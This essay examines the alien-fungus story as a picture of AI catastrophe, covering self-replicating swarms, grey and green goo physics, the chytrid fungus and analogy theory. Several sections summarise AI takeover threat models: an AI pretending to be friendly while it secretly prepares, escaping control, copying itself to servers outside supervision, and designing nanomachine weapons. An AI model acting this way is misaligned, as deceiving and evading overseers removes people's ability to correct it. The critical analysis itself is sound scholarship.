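# The Alien Fungus as a Model of AI Threat, and the Use of Science Fiction in Reasoning About AI Risk

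## What is the alien-fungus scenario, and how is it used to picture an AI catastrophe?

The alien-fungus scenario is a story pattern about an organism from elsewhere that spreads by spores, consumes what it lands on and cannot be removed once it has spread. In a typical version, spores arrive on a meteorite or the hull of a returning spacecraft. They settle on soil, timber, crops and skin, and each patch of growth releases more spores. At first people report only a local nuisance, a mould that bleach does not kill. By the time anyone works out how fast it grows, the wind has carried it to other continents, and burning one patch does not affect the rest. The fungus has no plan and no hostility towards anyone, and it would spread in the same way on an empty planet.

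People who write about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often use similar scenarios, with a swarm of microscopic machines or a self-copying program in place of the fungus. No book or paper seems to have used the fungus itself as a model of AI, so it makes more sense to treat it as a type of story than as somebody's thesis. These scenarios are used to make different claims. Sometimes a very capable AI designs the swarm and releases it as a weapon. Sometimes the AI itself spreads from computer to computer. And some writers only want to show that a thing can kill people without meaning them any harm. Accepting one of these claims is not yet a reason to accept the others, because the first depends on facts about chemistry and engineering, the second on facts about computer networks, and the third on facts about how an AI system comes to have aims.

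### Spores, pods and swarms in fiction

Some of the imagery draws on real plant disease. Rose (2009), in *The Mycologically Strange*, opens a survey of fungi in science fiction with the potato blight that ruined the Irish crop in 1846 and 1847. More than a million people starved. The blight organism behaves much like a fungus, although biologists now class it as an oomycete, or water mould. Rose quotes the mycologist E. C. Large, who gave a crude idea of what blight does to a potato plant by asking readers to picture a man with seaweed growing out of his mouth and nostrils while its roots choked his lungs. In Stanley Weinbaum's pulp story "Parasite Planet" (1935), the "doughpot" is a crawling mass of white protoplasm that can reach twenty tons. Rose considers this formless, voracious creature the archetype of the slime moulds in later science fiction.

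Four better-known novels show how much the invader can vary. In H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898), the Martians bring, perhaps by accident, a red weed that chokes English rivers. The weed cannot think or plan as the Martians do, and earthly bacteria destroy both. In Jack Finney's *The Body Snatchers* (1955), seed pods drift in from space and grow into copies of the people of a small Californian town. The pods have no intentions, but the copies keep the memories and cunning of the originals and set about distributing more pods. The invader in Michael Crichton's *The Andromeda Strain* (1969) is a mindless microbe that comes down with a satellite and kills nearly everyone in a desert town by clotting their blood, then mutates into a form that attacks plastic but not people. In Stanisław Lem's *The Invincible* (1964), a spaceship's crew land on a planet inhabited by tiny metal machines,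 the descendants of automata that another civilisation left behind. When threatened, the machines gather into clouds and wipe the memories of people and computers. No single machine is intelligent, and Lem gives little reason to call the cloud intelligent either.

None of the four stories ends with a growth that nothing can stop, as the composite does. The weed rots, the pods leave Earth when a few people resist them, the microbe turns harmless to humans, and Lem's swarm stays on its own planet. The composite distills such stories into a stronger claim than any of them makes.

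Whether the invader has a mind matters a good deal when the scenario is applied to AI. The novelist Ruthanna Emrys, writing in the magazine Strange Horizons, notes that fungal horror plays on two fears: that an alien intelligence will replace human intelligence, and that mindless mushrooms will. According to another essay in Strange Horizons, little of this comes from the biology of fungi. Even the most disturbing parasites are closely adapted to the life and habits of their hosts, and many fungi live in partnership with other organisms. In the essay's reading, the fungus that eats everything is a portrait of a human economy bent on endless growth.

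"Grey goo" is the machine version of the fungus: a hypothetical swarm of molecule-sized machines that consumes living matter to make more of itself. The engineer Eric Drexler introduced the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986). In a later article, Drexler and Chris Phoenix defined a self-replicator as an engineered system that can duplicate itself exactly in an environment with limited resources. *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (2015), an astronomy paper on the traces such a disaster might leave for distant observers, uses their definition. Phoenix and Drexler thought the disaster would be easy to avoid if engineers designed wisely and armies showed restraint. Manufacturers have little use for free-roaming replicators, and using a central computer to guide production would probably be safer and cheaper.

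### What the AI terms mean

Companies already sell language models and AI agents. A language model is a program that has learned from a huge body of text to predict how text continues, well enough to answer questions and write software. Its model weights, a very large set of numbers, store what it has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run a copy. An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that let it take many steps towards a task.

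Misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. It need not be hostile, and it may be too weak to do much damage. For example, an agent that is told to make a failing software test pass and deletes the test instead is misaligned in a small way. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Such a system could do exactly what its makers hoped.

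*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out the steps that warnings of AI catastrophe usually combine. Developers first build an AI that performs well across a wide range of tasks, as humans do. Such a system might then improve its own design, and each improvement would make the next one easier, a loop that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. If its aims clash with human interests, it could escape control. The argument relies on a thesis that philosophers call instrumental convergence, which holds that almost any final goal gives a system reason to stay in operation, gather resources and keep its goals from being changed. For example, a system can't achieve its goal after somebody has switched it off. Writers add spores or swarms to this argument when they try to describe what would physically happen next.

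### The swarm as a weapon

The best-known scholarly version is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, divides the takeover into four phases. First, researchers make a "seed" AI that becomes increasingly helpful at improving itself. Second, the AI takes over most of that work, and its abilities grow rapidly. Third, it secretly prepares, drawing up a long-term plan and pretending to be friendly. Fourth, it acts openly, perhaps by killing the humans at the outset to remove opposition. Bostrom suggests it might do this with self-replicating biotechnology or nanotechnology, because something that copies itself can cover the globe from a tiny starting stock.

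The blog post *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence* (2016) quotes Bostrom's warning that "Many of the points made in this book are probably wrong". But he added that he thought the alternatives in the literature were substantially worse, including the default view that people can ignore superintelligence for the time being.

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI ruin*, told a similar story with much less hedging. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the essay is a numbered list of reasons to expect that a smarter-than-human AI would kill everyone. The passage on nanotechnology is under the second point in the version on MIRI's website. In it, an AI with internet access gets people who do not know what they are dealing with to do the first physical work. After some intermediate stages, this leads to bacterium-sized machines that copy themselves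 using sunlight and elements in the air. The machines spread through the atmosphere, enter human bodies and kill everyone at the same moment.

Yudkowsky offers the swarm as one example of his general claim that a sufficiently powerful mind, given a moderately wide channel to the outside world, would not find it hard to become independent of human infrastructure and then overpower humanity. He treats the nanomachines as a lower bound on what such a mind could do, and relies on earlier technical analysis of what nanotechnology permits. Showing that the swarm could not work would therefore weaken the essay without refuting it, because Yudkowsky could name another route. But he would have to supply that route, since the essay relies on nanotechnology to "carry the point".

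Critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could solve the protein-folding problem, that is, work out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Yudkowsky remarks that this objection has become less common since AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. The objection did age badly, but the evidence is still hard to interpret, because predicting a protein's shape is a much narrower task than designing a machine that feeds itself, copies itself and survives outdoors. Physics also limits how fast any such machine could grow, whoever designed it. Yudkowsky himself says that nobody could train an AI to design one by letting it fail a million times, as one can when training it to play Go. The AI would have to get a new physical technology right by applying what it had learned elsewhere. Its record in laboratory and engineering work that departs from known designs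 would be much better evidence of whether it could do so than its exam scores.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis challenged an earlier step in the argument in his review of Bostrom's book, which the reading group quotes. Bostrom argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity had given humans a spectacular gain in power over other animals. Davis answered that the much larger increase before humans appeared had brought no such gain. Bostrom compares a supercomputer's relation to man with a man's relation to a mouse, and Davis asks what follows if it is more like an elephant's relation to a mouse. Given this objection, anyone who infers that a much cleverer AI could make a swarm needs to justify that inference, though the objection does not show that intelligence is useless for building weapons.

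According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), people who argue that AI could take over suddenly typically do not spell out the physical route to catastrophe. They argue instead that disaster is the default outcome once somebody has built a superintelligence. The nanomachine passages supply an imagined route. Readers can then mistake its vividness for support for the argument, or think that a flaw in it refutes the argument.

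Someone could also build the weapon without any AI being misaligned. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, holds that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would confer, together with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, and that many people dismiss the whole risk because they find a rogue AI implausible. On that view, a government or a small group could ask an obedient AI for the swarm. This possibility also makes Phoenix and Drexler's argument less reassuring. They argue that sensible engineers have no use for free-roaming replicators, which is a reason not to fear an industrial accident but applies much less to a designer who wants the replicators to roam.

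### The AI as the spore

Other writers compare the AI itself to the invader. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a profile of Bostrom, presents superintelligence as a new kind of life that might outcompete humans. *X-Risks and S-Risks From Alien Invasion* (2025) calls the common analogy between AI and an alien life form flawed from the start, because people have opportunities to shape an AI that they would never have with visitors from another planet. Developers can alter, repeat or abandon the months of training that produce a language model, whereas a spore would arrive already formed.

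The comparison works better for copying, because model weights are data, which a computer can duplicate. Software has also long been able to self-propagate, meaning that each new copy can produce further copies without outside help. The worm Stuxnet, which attacked industrial control systems in 2010, reportedly disabled about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, as *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* recounts. It probably used no modern AI, so a self-copying program can break machinery without understanding anything. However, a worm is small and runs on ordinary computers, while a capable model's weights take up a lot of space and need expensive hardware to run at a useful speed.

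Writers often blur that difference. The blog post *A grim stealth takeoff scenario* (2025) rejects a Yudkowsky scenario, which its author remembers as mosquito drones carrying a virus, and offers what it calls a more plausible one. A laboratory's superintelligence, apparently contained, slips simple self-replicating programs onto the internet, which soon number in the billions. A simple script is hardly a copy of the superintelligence that wrote it. If the scripts are the AI's instruments, the post has described a weapon again, with software in place of nanomachines. If they are meant to be the AI itself, the scenario needs an explanation of how a mind that required a laboratory's computers can run as simple scripts.

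Among the abilities that would make an AI dangerous, Yudkowsky's *AGI ruin* lists being smart enough to build a nanosystem separately from being smart enough to break into other machines and build something smarter than itself on them. The second ability needs no new chemistry. Its plausibility depends on how well companies guard their models' weights, how much suitable hardware an intruder could take over or rent, and how quickly the owners would notice. Researchers can measure and test these things, and what real systems have done so far is direct evidence about them.

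A fungus does its damage by growing, because it eats what it grows on. However well an AI copied itself onto stolen servers, the copying would only use up electricity and somebody's money. Any catastrophe would have to come from what the copies did next.

### Deadly without malice

The most modest use of the fungus is to show that something can hurt people without hating them. This answers the objection that machines wouldn't hurt anyone because they feel no hatred. One example is enough to defeat that objection, whether it is real, like the potato blight in Ireland, or fictional, like the alien fungus.

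Bostrom usually makes the point with paper clips. In Noema's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, he imagines an AI whose only goal is to make as many as possible. It would have reason to get rid of humans, because they might switch it off and because the atoms in their bodies could be made into paper clips. The MIRI edition of *AGI ruin* similarly says that an AI does not need to hate people to hurt them.

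The paper-clip machine and the fungus are both indifferent, but they differ in nearly everything else. A fungus has no goal and cannot foresee anything or wait for the right moment. The paper-clip machine is dangerous because it has a goal, works out that people are an obstacle and, in Yudkowsky's account, gives no sign of this until it is almost certain to win. Readers who picture misaligned AI as a fungus may expect something mindless, visible and steadily growing, when the argument is about something that plans and hides.

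An older fable, the sorcerer's apprentice, fits better in this respect. It goes back at least to the Greek satirist Lucian in the second century, and the philosopher Maarten Boudry retells it in his essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* The apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water but has forgotten the spell that stops it. He splits it with an axe, and both halves go on fetching water. Like the fungus, the brooms copy themselves and have no malice. But their story is much closer to what people mean by misalignment, because a person gave the order and the brooms cause a flood by carrying it out too well.

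None of these stories includes an estimate of how often such a catastrophe would happen. An indifferent thing can be deadly, but to conclude that the AI systems companies are building will probably be deadly, one needs to know what aims training produces, whether those aims conflict with human welfare, and whether a system would pursue them whatever the consequences. Experiments on trained models can provide some of this information.

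### Stories that run the claims together

A single story can combine all these claims. The programmer John Walker, reviewing *Superintelligence* on his website Fourmilab in September 2014, expanded the paper-clip example. In his version, a factory's computer system becomes superintelligent, copies itself around the world overnight and manipulates financial markets to pay for its work. It finds that most of its raw material lies in the Earth's core, and takes the planet apart with self-replicating nanomachines, without malice toward anyone. Walker calls the example light-hearted, and it works as an illustration of a badly chosen goal. As a forecast, it would be right only if the network intrusion, the market manipulation, the nanomachines and the unchanging goal were all real. Evidence for any one of these is little evidence for the others. For example, an AI that had spread to a million servers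 might still be unable to build anything.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on how the United States government might detect and respond to AI threats, includes a comparable story. AI agents invent weapons that people do not understand, such as self-replicating drones or nanobots, and the government deploys them for fear of falling behind its adversaries. As a first step, the AI could set up a smaller AI system on a remote data centre, outside the company's supervision. The authors call the story an illustration and say that this particular scenario seems quite unlikely on its own. They use it to ask what officials would be able to notice. Any signs of a hidden AI system would be in data centre records, while signs of a new weapon would be in laboratories and military procurement.

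## Could a self-replicating organism or machine swarm overrun the Earth?

The fear of a self-copying invader starts with a short calculation. If a cell containing 10⁻¹⁴ kilograms of carbon, about as much as a yeast cell, divided every two hours, its descendants would match the carbon in everything alive on Earth after eight days. Living things contain roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, which is 5.5 × 10²⁸ times as much as the cell. Growing by that factor takes about 96 doublings (the base-2 logarithm of the ratio).

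Better estimates of the starting quantities hardly change the answer. Freitas (2000) used a figure of 1,100 billion tonnes of carbon in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, a study of whether self-copying machines could consume all living things. That adds one doubling, or two hours. The growth would also be easy to overlook until late, because at the end of the seventh day the colony would still contain less than a two-thousandth of the carbon in living things.

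The gut bacterium *E. coli* can double every twenty minutes in a rich broth, six times as fast as the imaginary cell, yet it has not overrun the Earth. The arithmetic is correct, but growth continues at that rate only if every new cell has as much food, room and cooling as the first.

### Why the doubling stops

Cells in the middle of a colony soon use up the food around them, leaving only those at the rim with food. The rim then moves outward at a roughly steady speed *v*. After time *t*, the colony has radius *vt* and area π*v*²*t*², so its area grows with the square of time and no longer doubles at regular intervals. A ten-year-old patch needs about four more years to double its area, and a hundred-year-old patch needs about forty-one. A front that advances 100 kilometres a year takes 200 years to reach the far side of the Earth, 20,000 kilometres away.

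Spores partly avoid this limit, because each one that lands on fresh ground starts a new colony with its own rim. Freitas calculated the effect for machines that drift on the wind at 10 metres a second. They would need about 30 days to reach the whole globe from a single release site, three days from a hundred evenly spaced sites, and about six hours from ten thousand, because the time is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of sites. He concluded that distance alone would not stop a swarm if somebody released it in enough places. The 200-year figure is therefore reasonable for a creeping mould but too long for something that flies.

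But to keep spreading, an organism or machine must also copy itself where it lands. Epidemiologists use the reproduction number, the average number of new copies that one copy produces. A population grows while this number is above one and shrinks while it is below one. A fungus can shed billions of spores and still dwindle if, on average, fewer than one of them grows into a patch that sheds spores in turn. Most of the Earth's surface is sea, ice, sand or rock, and even where there is light and water, one missing ingredient can limit growth. In much of the open ocean, a shortage of iron limits the growth of plankton.

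### What a real killer fungus has done

Chytridiomycosis, a fungal disease of amphibians, has already killed wild animals on several continents. One species, *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, usually called the chytrid fungus, has caused nearly all the known damage. In *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity* (2019), Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues concluded that the disease had contributed to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species, or 6.5% of those described. Ninety of the 501 were confirmed or presumed extinct in the wild, and another 124 had lost more than 90% of their numbers.

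Parts of this history closely resemble the story. The fungus probably came from Asia, and people helped spread it around the world. It infects many kinds of host and persists in animals that tolerate it, so it does not disappear when a vulnerable population does. The declines peaked in the 1980s, but researchers discovered the fungus only in 1998. *Evolution of research on global amphibian declines* describes how herpetologists debated in the meantime whether some of the losses were natural fluctuations.

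The figure of 501 species is disputed. Lambert et al. (2020) could not reproduce the evidence ratings from the data that Scheele and colleagues had published. About 22% of the relevant cells in the data table were blank or unclear. When Lambert et al. applied the stated rules, more than half of the species changed category, and many fell to the lowest one, in which the only evidence is an expert's opinion. Even in the original ratings, only 4.6% of the species had robust sampling from before and after the decline. Lambert et al. accepted that the disease had harmed amphibians but doubted that anyone could tell from these data which species it had harmed, or how many.

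Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2020) stood by their original number in *Response to Comment on "Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity"*. They replied that the four columns the critics had used were only part of the evidence for the ratings, which also drew on 454 references and the judgement of people who knew the animals. They pointed out that the critics' method cast doubt on some of the best-documented cases. They also defended using older papers that attributed declines to other causes. For instance, a 1989 study recorded a decline in Australia's corroboree frogs during a drought, and later research showed that chytridiomycosis had played a part.

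The reply explains why the published table was incomplete, but outsiders still can't reproduce the ratings from it, so the total is best read as an informed judgement by specialists. Other biologists still use it. Ringwaldt, Troy and colleagues (2026), for example, write of over 500 species in *Differential Susceptibility May Not Drive Chytridiomycosis Related Declines in Multi‐Host Amphibian Communities*. The exact total matters little here, because even if the true number were half as large, one mindless organism would still have devastated animals across several continents before anybody knew it existed.

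The chytrid fungus has not wiped out every species it has infected, though. According to *Biodiversity is decimated by the cascading effects of the amphibian-killing chytrid fungus*, researchers have directly observed deaths from it only in amphibians. They had sampled 2,525 amphibian species and found at least one infected animal in 1,375 of them, far more species than have declined. The spores in the story are much hardier than the real fungus, which dies when it dries out and lasts for days to weeks outside a host in water or moist soil. *Double-edged effects of aquatic environmental biofilms on Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis growth and inhibition* notes that nobody has identified a dormant spore stage.

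Some hosts have also survived. Of 292 surviving species whose population trends Scheele and colleagues knew, 60 showed early signs of recovery, mostly small increases in single populations. *Simultaneous Detection of Missing Amphibians and Their Fungal Pathogen* reports that a search for environmental DNA in Brazil detected a frog that had been missing for over 40 years, and suggests that some threatened species are living alongside the fungus. Epidemics in wild animals usually subside into this sort of coexistence unless the host or the pathogen dies out first, and Scheele and colleagues listed 90 host species as lost.

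### Why warm bodies are hard to infect

Unlike frogs, people are usually warmer than their surroundings, which helps protect them from fungi. Robert and Casadevall (2009), in *Vertebrate Endothermy Restricts Most Fungi as Potential Pathogens*, examined the heat tolerance of 4,802 fungal strains from 144 genera and found that most could not grow at mammalian body temperature. Between 30 and 40 °C, each extra degree excluded about another 6% of the strains, so a fever could shut out fungi that can grow at normal body temperature.

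The same bat can resist a fungus when warm and be vulnerable to it when cold. The fungus that causes white-nose syndrome grows best in the cold, so it cannot grow on bats in summer, when they are warm, but infects them in winter, when hibernation cools them. *Distribution and impact of yeast thermal tolerance permissive for mammalian infection* describes how waking the sick bats and keeping them warm cures them.

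*Fungi and the Rise of Mammals* argues that body heat and immunity together protect mammals from fungi, and uses rabbits as an example. Rabbits have a core temperature of 40 to 41 °C and naturally resist the fungus *Cryptococcus neoformans*. The fungus can infect a rabbit's cooler skin or the surface of its eye, but it does not spread from there. If researchers suppress the rabbit's immune system with steroids, however, the infection quickly kills it.

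There are exceptions. Schuh and Gokhale (2026) report in *Candidozyma auris (Candida auris) as a harbinger of novel fungal pathogens* that 300 to 400 of about 148,000 described fungal species can infect humans. A recent example is *Candida auris*, a yeast that doctors in Japan first identified in 2009. It thrives at 37 °C, and some strains survive at up to 47 °C. It resists many drugs, stays alive on hospital surfaces for months and kills 30 to 60% of people who develop an invasive infection from it. Schuh and Gokhale suspect that a warming climate is selecting for fungi that tolerate more heat. There is suggestive evidence for this. *Environmental fungi from cool and warm neighborhoods in the heat island* cites an analysis of a large fungal collection in which samples from recent decades tolerated higher temperatures than older ones. But nobody has found where *C. auris* lives in the wild,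 so we don't yet know what made it heat-tolerant.

*C. auris* is about the closest thing medicine has seen to the fungus in the story, and it has mostly harmed people who were already very ill. By 2019 laboratories had recovered it from over 4,000 blood samples in 40 countries. That is alarming for hospitals, but it is far from a growth that covers crops and cities. The thermal barrier would not stop every conceivable invader, though. It exists because most of Earth's fungi evolved in places much cooler than a mammal's body. A fungus from a planet where the soil is at 40 °C would tolerate the temperature of a human lung.

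### An invader with foreign chemistry

An alien organism might be unable to feed on life on Earth. Biological molecules work largely by fitting together. An enzyme digests a protein by binding to a particular arrangement of atoms, and an immune cell detects a microbe by binding to molecules on its surface. An organism whose proteins had different building blocks might evade immune cells because they could not bind to it. But its enzymes would fit human flesh, wheat and timber just as badly, so it could starve in a forest. Microbes on Earth would have the same difficulty feeding on it, so the bacteria that kill Wells's red weed could do so only if the weed's chemistry was close enough to their own.

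The invader in the composite story can digest everything, but nothing can digest it, so the mismatch between it and life on Earth has to be one-way. An organism that lived on sunlight, air and minerals would not need to digest other life. It would compete for light and space, more like a weed than a disease.

Mirror bacteria are the nearest scientific counterpart. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and life on Earth uses almost exclusively one form of each. A mirror bacterium is a hypothetical cell that uses the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a cell might escape much of the immune defence of humans, other animals and plants. It might also resist the viruses and other microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check. The group urged researchers not to make one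 unless new evidence showed that it would be safe.

Mirror bacteria would have the same problem with food as an alien organism, because much of what they encountered would have the wrong handedness, so how well they would grow outdoors is an open question. But the warning about them does not depend on fast growth, because even a slow-growing organism can keep its reproduction number above one if almost nothing kills it.

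In the comments on *grey goo is unlikely* (2023), a post attacking the idea of self-copying nanomachines, the blogger was sceptical about the danger of mirror life, saying it would be no more capable or efficient than ordinary life and was "just maybe harder for immune systems to deal with". The blogger was not very worried and suspected that the timing of the warning had more to do with politics than with science, but saw no real benefit in making such cells. The point about efficiency is reasonable, but it does not address the scientists' worry about missing defences. Whether those defences would fail and whether the cells would find enough to eat matter much more than the motives behind the warning.

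### How hot a machine swarm would get

Machines differ from organisms because a designer could in principle choose materials that no organism uses. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, raised several concerns about Freitas's paper but thanked him for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had often lacked them. Freitas assumed a very capable machine of about 70 million atoms that could copy itself in 100 seconds and consume any kind of living matter. If nothing slowed it down, its descendants would convert the living world in about 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours.

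A machine swarm would have to consume living things, because little else on the Earth's surface supplies both carbon and energy. Ordinary rock contains far too little energy to run such machines. Living matter is about 23% carbon by weight, so at most about 23% of it could become carbon-based machines. Other elements could run short sooner. The published designs that Freitas examined need much more sulphur than organisms or rocks contain, and waiting for it could make copying up to 41 times slower. He thought better designs could avoid several of the other shortages.

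Heat is harder to design away. Breaking down molecules and building new ones releases waste heat, which Freitas put at about 100 megajoules for each kilogram with foreseeable methods. The Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more when it is warmer. Suppose the swarm may warm the surface to a temperature *T* and no further. The shortest time in which it can release a quantity of heat *E* is then

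*t* = *E* / (4π*R*²εσ*T*⁴ − *P*)

where *R* is the Earth's radius, ε measures how well the surface radiates, σ is a physical constant and *P* is the power of the sunlight that the surface absorbs. The first term in the brackets is what the planet radiates at temperature *T*. Subtracting the sunlight leaves the room for the swarm's own heat.

A swarm that warmed the Earth by 4 °C would release about 10¹⁶ watts of heat, roughly a twentieth of the sunlight reaching the planet. Freitas calculated that, at that rate, converting all living matter would take about 20 months, assuming 100 megajoules per kilogram and a total mass of about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. On the same assumptions, a faster swarm that took 12 days over its final doubling would raise the average surface temperature to the boiling point of water. Heat would also limit a swarm early in its growth. In one of Freitas's examples, the swarm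 has to slow down when it amounts to only 0.001% of living matter, with 17 doublings left.

The 20-month figure is uncertain. It implies a total of about 5 × 10²³ joules, but Freitas estimates elsewhere in the paper that burning the entire living world would release only about 10²³. The swarm could draw the rest from sunlight, but most of that sunlight would have warmed the surface anyway. If 10²³ joules is the right figure, a swarm could finish in about four months with the same 4 °C of warming. Efficiency matters even more. Drexler thought that a nearly ideal process might waste only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, which would allow a final doubling in about 1,000 seconds without boiling anything. Freitas answered that nobody had a design anywhere near this efficient. So the heat limit rules out a catastrophe within hours for any machine that engineers can currently describe, but not one within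 months.

Freitas argued that people would see a fast swarm coming, not that heat alone would save them. He chose 4 °C because he thought it was near the level of warming that climatologists would notice immediately. By his formula, a swarm that took twenty years would add only about a third of a degree, so temperature readings would be a poor way to detect it. But people would notice the missing forests, and living things would keep growing back. Freitas estimated that a swarm would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of the world's living matter each year just to outpace regrowth.

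He also considered swarms that do not eat living things. One kind would multiply on the seabed, using carbon from methane deposits and dissolved carbon dioxide. Another would float in the air and build copies of itself from the atmosphere using sunlight, much like the machines in Yudkowsky's scenario. The heat limit barely constrains the second kind, because a machine that runs on sunlight adds little extra heat. Freitas thought that building such machines from air alone would be very difficult, though not impossible in theory, and that each would need between 1,000 and 10,000 seconds to copy itself.

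Freitas thought early detection was feasible in every case if people prepared for it. The amphibian declines are a reason for caution, because biologists saw frogs disappearing for years before they found the cause. Detection would also be of little use to defenders who couldn't respond, and the defences Freitas had in mind rely on nanotechnology as advanced as the swarm's own. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, his later book with Ralph Merkle, repeats his conclusion that countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop.

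### Grey goo against green goo

All of this assumes that somebody can build the machine. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, found it highly uncertain whether anyone could, and added that such machines would not arise without deliberate design. The blog post *grey goo is unlikely* goes further and argues that chemistry rules out microscopic machines that outperform living cells by working in a fundamentally different way.

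The argument is that none of the proposed advantages is practical. Metal parts would corrode quickly at that size, and a machine containing a lot of rare metal could not find enough of it to copy itself. A dry interior would not work, because at small scales parts stick together without liquid between them. Nanotechnology enthusiasts favour diamond, but assembling it atom by atom requires a high vacuum and chemicals that would wreck the rest of the machinery. A machine with a diamond shell also could not take the shell apart at low temperature to divide.

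The central objection is that the tiny robot arm engineers imagine, which puts each atom in its place, could not control the chemistry of a machine that feeds itself. Such a machine has to capture particular molecules and use the energy from one reaction to drive another. The blogger thinks only something like an enzyme, a flexible molecule that changes shape as it works, can do that. At ordinary temperatures flexible molecules shake violently, so a rigid arm using them as tools could not place anything accurately. The designer ends up needing enzymes, water and the apparatus that cells use to make proteins, at which point the machine is a cell and no longer needs the robot arm.

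Commenters found gaps in the post's argument. Thomas Kwa asked what was wrong with the diamond-building tools that chemists have simulated, which do not look like enzymes, and complained that the post made too many points for a non-specialist to check. Another reader objected that the post usually rules out one change at a time, when a designer could combine changes that solve each other's problems. This reader also thought a dry machine could plausibly copy itself more slowly than bacteria do and still be worth building for other purposes. These replies show that the post does not prove such machines impossible. But a simulated tool that places a few atoms in a vacuum is far from a machine that lives outdoors on leaves, and the people who expect such a machine have yet to describe one that overcomes all the objections at once. The blogger concludes only that worrying about this particular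 weapon is a waste of time, not that superintelligence is harmless.

*Green goo is plausible* responds directly and accepts much of the chemistry. Its author reasons that if cells are already the best self-copying machines, the danger is a better organism. "Green goo" is an engineered plant-like growth that would cover the ground and live on sunlight. The author points to kudzu, a vine that has smothered parts of the American South, and argues that evolution is slow and has tried only a small share of what is possible. An intelligent designer could combine useful traits from many species and change the organism as its enemies adapted. None of this requires new physics, so the objections to diamond and robot arms do not apply.

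The dispute then depends on how fast the organism could spread. The author notes that a maize seed of 0.25 grams yields a cob a thousand times heavier in about 80 days, or ten doublings of eight days each. With a doubling time of a week, a patch 100 metres square would cover half the Earth's surface in eight months, and the other half one week later. A commenter calculated from the author's table that the patch's edge would by then be moving at 0.46 metres a second, and found that hard to believe.

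The required speed is higher than the table shows, because the table contains an error. A square that gains 10% in area each day must widen by about 5%. For the first patch that means 2.5 metres a day on each side, but the author gives 0.25, which is close to what kudzu can do. On the first day the edge would have to move ten times as fast as kudzu grows, and by the end it would have to move nearly 5 metres a second. The author proposes starting from many places at once. With ten thousand patches the required speed falls by a factor of a hundred, but at the end each edge would still have to advance about 4 kilometres a day.

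Energy sets a tighter limit, which extra starting points do not relax. The author compares the growth to a maize crop, which has about 1 kilogram of plant per square metre. At that density, the organism would have to add about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ kilograms to cover the second half of the Earth in a week. By Freitas's figures, all the plants on Earth together produce about 10¹³ kilograms a week, so green goo would have to grow about twenty-five times as fast on the same sunlight. The author expects it to save effort by eating existing plants and reusing their parts. That might help on land, but the oceans make up most of the area and, according to Freitas, contain only 0.02% of living matter.

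Critics in the comments predicted instead that the process would take centuries. One argued that faster metabolism would make the organism cook itself, but this objection is weak because ordinary crops nearly reach the doubling time in question. The same commenter was more convincing about the opposition the organism would face. Fire, herbicide and harvesting machines all move faster than plants grow, and people are very good at destroying vegetation. Another commenter suggested that anyone able to design green goo could first design a germ that killed it. The author replied that an engineered plant could have built-in protection against fire and infection, but each protection uses energy and material that would otherwise go into growth.

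None of these limits applies to a designed weed that took decades to spread. It could use no more energy than ordinary plants and spread no faster than species that people already carry around the world by accident. People would also have decades to study it and cut it back, and their success would depend on how well it adapted and how early they began.

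## Which features of a spreading fungus do AI systems share?

Even if a spreading organism could do great damage over several decades, that would be evidence about AI only if AI systems shared the features that cause the damage. Philosophers of science have developed tests for such arguments by analogy.

### How to judge an analogy

An argument by analogy starts from features that two things share and concludes that they probably share another. *Analogy bank for AI safety* gives an example: AI might do more harm than good, as cigarettes do, and governments regulate cigarettes, so they should regulate AI too. The argument works only if AI shares the features of cigarettes that justify regulating them.

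Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding between different elements, whether or not the elements are similar. A mould and an AI model can therefore be analogous even though one is an organism and the other is a computer file. But shared relations are not enough to justify carrying a conclusion from one case to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) shows this with an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as", applied to lines. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but we should not expect lines of the same length to do so.

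A similarity can even count against an analogy's conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that there could be life on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so it resembles Antarctica more closely now than it did then, but the added similarity is the cold, which makes life harder.

The philosopher Mary Hesse set out analogies as tables, with a column for each of the two things compared. Their features fall into three groups, which John Maynard Keynes had already named. The positive analogy is the features the two things share, the negative analogy is the features on which they differ, and the neutral analogy is the features that the familiar thing has but the other may or may not have. Hesse required the shared features to be causally linked, in the familiar case, to the feature that the argument carries over to the other. She also rejected an analogy if the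 two things were known to differ in an essential feature.

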